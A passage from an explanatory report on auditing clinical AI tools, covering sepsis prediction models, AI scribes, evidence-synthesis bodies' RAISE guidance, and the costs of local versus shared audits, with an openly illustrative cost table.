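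The two projects would catch different faults. A clinician who notices that an AI scribe has recorded the wrong drug can report it. Regular measurement is needed to find a sepsis model that gradually misses more cases after an update. Nobody will report the model, because each missed case looks like an ordinary late diagnosis.

Schabacker also advised hospitals to decide before launch who can override a device, who can switch it off for a whole unit and who can approve its return. Schabacker doubted that a clinician's quick glance at an AI-read X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital measures how many errors such glances catch. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association believes developers and health organisations share responsibility for what can go wrong, because much of it is outside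 a physician's control.

### What evidence-synthesis bodies ask

No regulator checks most tools for systematic reviews, so the organisations that publish reviews have set their own requirements. In a 2025 position statement, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence backed the RAISE guidance. They hold a review's authors responsible for the finished work, including the decision to use AI. Authors must be able to show that the tool does not undermine the review's methods. They must also maintain human oversight and report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement.

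These terms leave the review team responsible for checking the tool, much as Ontario left doctors to check their scribes' notes. Cochrane's more detailed advice is to verify a language-model tool's output or validate the tool within the review, which amounts to a small local audit for every project. Its checklist does not include a safety evaluation of the underlying model. That omission matters little for a tool that only sorts abstracts, but more for an agent that can also edit the review's data files.

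### Local audits and shared tests

Almost every study of Epic's models recommends that hospitals validate them locally, and the results support this advice. In the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, the first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network, so one hospital's result can mislead another even within the same network.

Hospitals can quickly collect the data for a local audit of a prediction model. To estimate the share of sepsis cases a model catches to within five percentage points either way, a hospital needs roughly 370 cases if the true share is about 60%. At the rates in the 2026 study, Emory's six hospitals would collect that many in 12 days and Oregon Health & Science University in 12 weeks. Software can identify the cases from the records, so the main expense is the analysts' time.

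A scribe is more expensive to audit because somebody has to compare each note with what people said. No good figures for this cost seem to have been published, so this example uses invented ones: a clinician needs ten minutes to check each note, and 95 health organisations use the same scribe.

| Approach | Notes checked | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each organisation audits 200 notes | 19,000 | 3,167 |
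| One shared audit of 1,000 notes, plus 30 notes at each organisation | 3,850 | 642 |

The shared approach takes about a fifth of the time, and the time saved grows with every update that calls for a new audit. It also measures the common error rate more precisely than any one organisation could, but its local checks are less precise. If 31% of notes contain an error, a sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, compared with 6 for a sample of 200. Checking 30 notes would detect a scribe that fails badly with a clinic's accents or specialty, but not one that is moderately worse there.

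Shared testing also deals with the problem Fox and colleagues found, since one auditor with one standard makes products comparable. But vendors have more reason to tune their products to a test that decides 95 contracts than to one that decides only one. To limit this, the organisers would have to keep the recordings secret, replace them regularly and run the products themselves, which Ontario did not do.
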